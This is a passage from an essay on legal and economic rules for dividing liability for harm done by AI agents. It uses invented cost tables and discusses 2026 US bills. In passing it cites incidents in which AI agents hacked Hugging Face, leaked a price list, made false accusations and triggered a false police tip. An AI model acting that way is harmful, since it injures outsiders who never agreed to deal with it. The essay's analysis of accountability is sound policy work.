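A rule for dividing responsibility also has to cover missing evidence. Hu and colleagues would not let a party use its own poor records as an excuse. Yao would let courts presume the worst against whoever controlled the logging, and Singhal would make closed developers disprove their part in a harm. All three count the doubt against the party that could have removed it. With OpenClaw, that party could be the developers, whose program deletes old logs, or the deployer, who never moved them to permanent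 storage. The deployer seems the better choice if the documentation mentions the deletion.

### An example with prices

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the importer's email assistant causes an expected $500 of harm to outsiders each year. The importer can spend $50 to move confidential files out of the agent's reach, which would cut the harm by 70%. The model provider can spend $20 per customer on further training, which would cut it by 30%. The scaffold developer can spend $100 per customer on better checks of addresses and attachments, which would cut it by 60%. Each precaution removes its percentage of whatever harm the others leave.

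| Who takes precautions | Precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| Provider | $20 | $350 | $370 | $130 |
| Scaffold developer | $100 | $200 | $300 | $200 |
| Deployer | $50 | $150 | $200 | $300 |
| Provider and scaffold developer | $120 | $140 | $260 | $240 |
| Deployer and scaffold developer | $150 | $60 | $210 | $290 |
| Deployer and provider | $70 | $105 | $175 | $325 |
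| All three | $170 | $42 | $212 | $288 |

Economists who study law often recommend making the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning the party that can reduce the total cost most. Here that is the deployer. If the deployer has to pay for all the harm, it will spend $50 to prevent $350 of harm. But the provider then has no reason to spend $20 to prevent another $45 of harm, even though the total cost is lowest when both spend.

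The deployer could in principle pay the provider $20 to take its precaution. That might work between two companies of similar size, but it won't work when the deployer is one customer among a million, because the provider trains a single model for all of them and each customer would prefer to let the others pay.

Adding the scaffold developer raises the total cost, because its $100 precaution prevents only $63 of harm once the other two have acted. A court that required every available precaution would bring the total to $212, more than if the deployer had acted alone.

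Dividing the bill in proportion to control doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. If the deployer and provider split it 70 to 30, matching the harm each can prevent, spending $20 would save the provider only 30% of $45, or $13.50, so it does nothing. An even split would work, since the provider would save $22.50. Any split that gives the provider between about 44% and 80% of the bill would lead both to act. A court would have to know all the prices to find the share that prevents the most harm, which can be quite different from the share that looks fair.

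A negligence rule avoids this difficulty because it holds each party liable for failing to take a worthwhile precaution, whatever its share. The next table compares several rules, assuming that courts judge carelessness correctly and that the parties make no side deals.

| Rule | Who takes precautions | Total cost | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays for everything | Deployer | $200 | Deployer |
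| Provider pays for everything | Provider | $370 | Provider |
| Each party pays only if careless | Deployer and provider | $175 | Victims |
| Deployer pays, and can recover from a careless provider | Deployer and provider | $175 | Deployer |
| Provider pays, and can recover from a careless deployer | Deployer and provider | $175 | Provider |

The last three rules lead to the same precautions but differ in who bears the remaining $105. Under ordinary negligence, the victims bear it because nobody was careless. That is hard to justify to a supplier that never agreed to deal with an agent.

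Negligence can also encourage people to run agents that aren't worth running. Suppose the agent saves the importer $120 a year. Under negligence the importer pays $50 for its own precaution and probably another $20 through the provider's prices, so it comes out $50 ahead. But its suppliers lose $105, which leaves the whole group $55 worse off. The importer has no reason to stop using the agent, as it would under strict liability.

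Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply. In a negligence case, a judge has to decide whether a change to a language model's training would have been worth its cost. Under strict liability, the provider makes that judgment and pays if it is wrong. Yao discusses law professor David Vladeck's argument that advanced AI may leave strict liability as the only stable rule. Yao prefers to keep fault-based liability where the trace shows what happened, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better where that evidence really is unavailable.

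The main argument against strict liability is that it makes careful companies pay for other people's carelessness. A right to recover their losses from the careless party largely meets this objection, though it works less well when that party has no money.

### Deployers who can't pay or don't know

Suppose the $500 comes from a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $500,000 loss, and the deployer owns only $50,000. It can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is $50 a year. The precaution costs $50 and would reduce that liability to $15, a saving of only $35, so the deployer doesn't take it, although it would spare other people $350 of expected harm. In this example, liability gives a deployer a financial reason to take the precaution only if it has more than about $71,000 to lose.

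Ignorance has the same effect. A rich deployer that wrongly believes the expected harm is $50 will also see a saving of $35 and do nothing. A court can hold it liable for what it should have known, which compensates the victim but comes too late to prevent that harm.

The scaffold developer's precaution isn't worth its cost when the deployer is careful, but it becomes worthwhile when the deployer does nothing. With only the provider acting, $350 of harm remains, and the scaffold developer can remove $210 of it for $100.

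A scaffold developer rarely knows which customers are careful and usually has to build one product for all of them. With these numbers, the developer's precaution is worth taking if more than about a quarter of its customers are careless. A product for hobbyists should therefore have stricter defaults than one sold only to companies with IT departments, and a court should expect more of the developer that sells to hobbyists.

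A warning from the scaffold developer may be cheaper than the $100 safeguard. If it persuaded a deployer that doesn't know the risk to take its own precaution, it would be the better option as long as it cost less than $85. Most warnings would cost far less, but many people ignore them, and a warning does nothing about a deployer that understands the risk and has no money.

Compulsory insurance would help with insolvency. If an insurer charged $150 to deployers that restrict their agents' access and $500 to those that don't, a poor deployer would have the same reason to be careful as a rich one. Yao mentions that insurers have begun to sell AI liability policies and suggests lower premiums for agents with confirmation steps and reliable logs.

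The best general rule is probably that a business that deploys an agent should pay the agent's victims first, and can then recover the money from a provider or scaffold developer that skipped a worthwhile precaution. When a private customer uses a commercial assistant, the company that sells the assistant should pay first, and can then recover from the customer if the customer was careless. The company can insure the risk across all its customers, and a victim can find it. The objection is that the company will charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones. Car insurers also do this to some extent, but they can charge careful drivers less.

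### Volunteers and open weights

This rule works poorly when the scaffold is free. Suppose 10,000 people run a free scaffold, and each agent causes $105 of expected harm a year even when the deployer and provider are careful. Strict liability would cost the volunteers who wrote the scaffold $1.05 million a year. They have no sales revenue to pay this, so they would stop publishing, or publish anonymously, which would be worse for victims.

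Burgess would leave the risk with the user, who accepted it along with the open-source licence. This is reasonable between the volunteers and the user, but a licence binds only the people who agree to it, and Shambaugh never accepted OpenClaw's terms. A better approach is to move the duty to whoever first uses the code commercially, including by selling or hosting it. Volunteers should be liable only for something like knowingly hiding a dangerous flaw. This gives them little legal reason to choose safe defaults, though in practice they do change their defaults after criticism.

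The provider of an open-weight model loses much of its ability to correct mistakes, because it can publish a better version but can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. It still shaped how the model behaves, so it should answer for flaws it could reasonably have found before release. Anyone who removes the model's safeguards should take over the provider's responsibility for what happens as a result.

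Singhal's choice between staying closed and registering also fits open-weight models poorly, because a provider can register how it trained such a model but not how thousands of strangers run it.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, senators and witnesses discussed how hard it is to supervise models that run on users' own machines. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the hearing, also describes the wider dispute over open-weight models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban these models, because they strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they are more likely to have the opposite effect. Lawmakers can use liability rules instead of choosing between a ban and a complete exemption, but the tests required before release would have to be fairly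 demanding, since the provider gets no second chance.

When a hobbyist with no money runs an open-weight model in a volunteer-built scaffold, none of these rules gets the victim paid. Yao accepts that the paper's approach settles who should be liable but not how the victim gets compensated, and points to compulsory insurance or compensation funds. An anonymous operator won't buy insurance unless a mail service or website requires proof of it. A fund would pay victims whether or not the operator was insured, but the money would have to come from taxpayers or from a levy on companies that had done nothing wrong. That seems acceptable when an agent has seriously injured someone, but much harder to defend when it has published an insulting blog post.

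### Proposals in Washington

In early October 2026, American politicians had proposals that matched most of these rules.

| Proposal | Who would answer | Is fault required? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators, for hacking | Yes | Announced on 1 October |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | No | Draft, published that month |
| Paul Ohm's testimony | Developers and deployers | Not for serious injury or death | Advice to a Senate subcommittee |
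| The administration's position | Whoever existing law makes liable | Usually | Current policy |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Each company, for its own technology | Does not cover compensation | Announced on 29 September; voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force notice | AI companies, for reporting and repair | Does not cover compensation | Issued on 9 October |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley said it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill follows the rule of control but covers only hacking, so it would apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not to a leaked price list or a false accusation.

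As 葉 summarises it, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, much lower than recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage, which would preserve the present law's incentive not to monitor agents. Applying "should have known" to operators as well would remove that incentive, though perhaps it should apply only to civil claims, since prison is a severe penalty for failing to notice something.

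Reports disagree about whether the senators had introduced the bill. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, announced it on 1 October. That same day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it. A day later, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) still described plans to introduce it.

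Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposes strict liability for AI developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that her draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The bill was still a draft on 10 October, according to Stanciuc.

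This would help outsiders such as Horak most, because they would no longer have to prove what went wrong inside a company. But in the example with prices, making only the provider pay had the highest total cost, at $370. If deployers also remained liable for their own carelessness, the total would fall to $175. The final text should therefore state that a developer can recover money from a careless deployer. It should also specify whether "developer" means the company that trained the model, the one that wrote the scaffold, or both, and how the rule applies to volunteers.

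Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, recommended a mixture of existing law and new rules to Hawley's subcommittee. He thought that state liability law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already reach many cases, and he praised the common law for adapting old principles to new situations. He also saw gaps, and LaCasse reports that he suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack, and making both strictly liable for deaths and serious physical injuries connected with such incidents.

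Limiting strict liability to death and serious injury makes sense, because these are the harms for which leaving the victim uncompensated is hardest to accept. But Ohm's strict liability rule would not have applied to any of the incidents involving Yue, Shambaugh, Replit or Hugging Face. Their victims would still have to show fault or, if the agent had broken into a computer, rely on the right to sue that Ohm proposes.

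David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, shares the Trump administration's preference for existing law. Relying on existing law lets courts decide each case on its facts and avoids defining an "agent" in a statute that may soon be out of date. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise that creators will be liable for what they build goes further than the law he relies on, under which a careful creator often owes no damages. Trahan's draft comes closer to what he promises.

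According to Roll Call, most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee worried about falling behind China. When a price list leaks, the supplier bears the cost even if no one is held liable. A good liability rule moves that cost to people who can reduce it. The worry is more reasonable when a rule holds developers liable for mistakes only their customers could prevent, because developers might then withhold useful products.

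The agreement that AI executives signed at the White House in September makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and describes layers of controls and audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but a victim can't sue over a moral obligation. The agreement could still matter in court. If a company skipped an audit it had promised, a lawyer might argue that the company was careless by its own standard.

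On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip that the Philadelphia police received, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate late notification, inadequate correction or "a failure to take responsibility", but Stanciuc's report mentions no deadline or penalty. Reporting is useful under any of these rules because victims can't make a claim if they never learn that an agent was involved.

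Other bills would supply evidence and standards that courts need for negligence cases. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create a duty to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights. The Stop Rogue AI Act, covered in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), would have NIST publish standards and best practices for securing agents. A judge could then compare a deployer's precautions with a published standard instead of having to define reasonable care from scratch. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin, would instead classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. This would end the dispute over whether software counts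 as a product.
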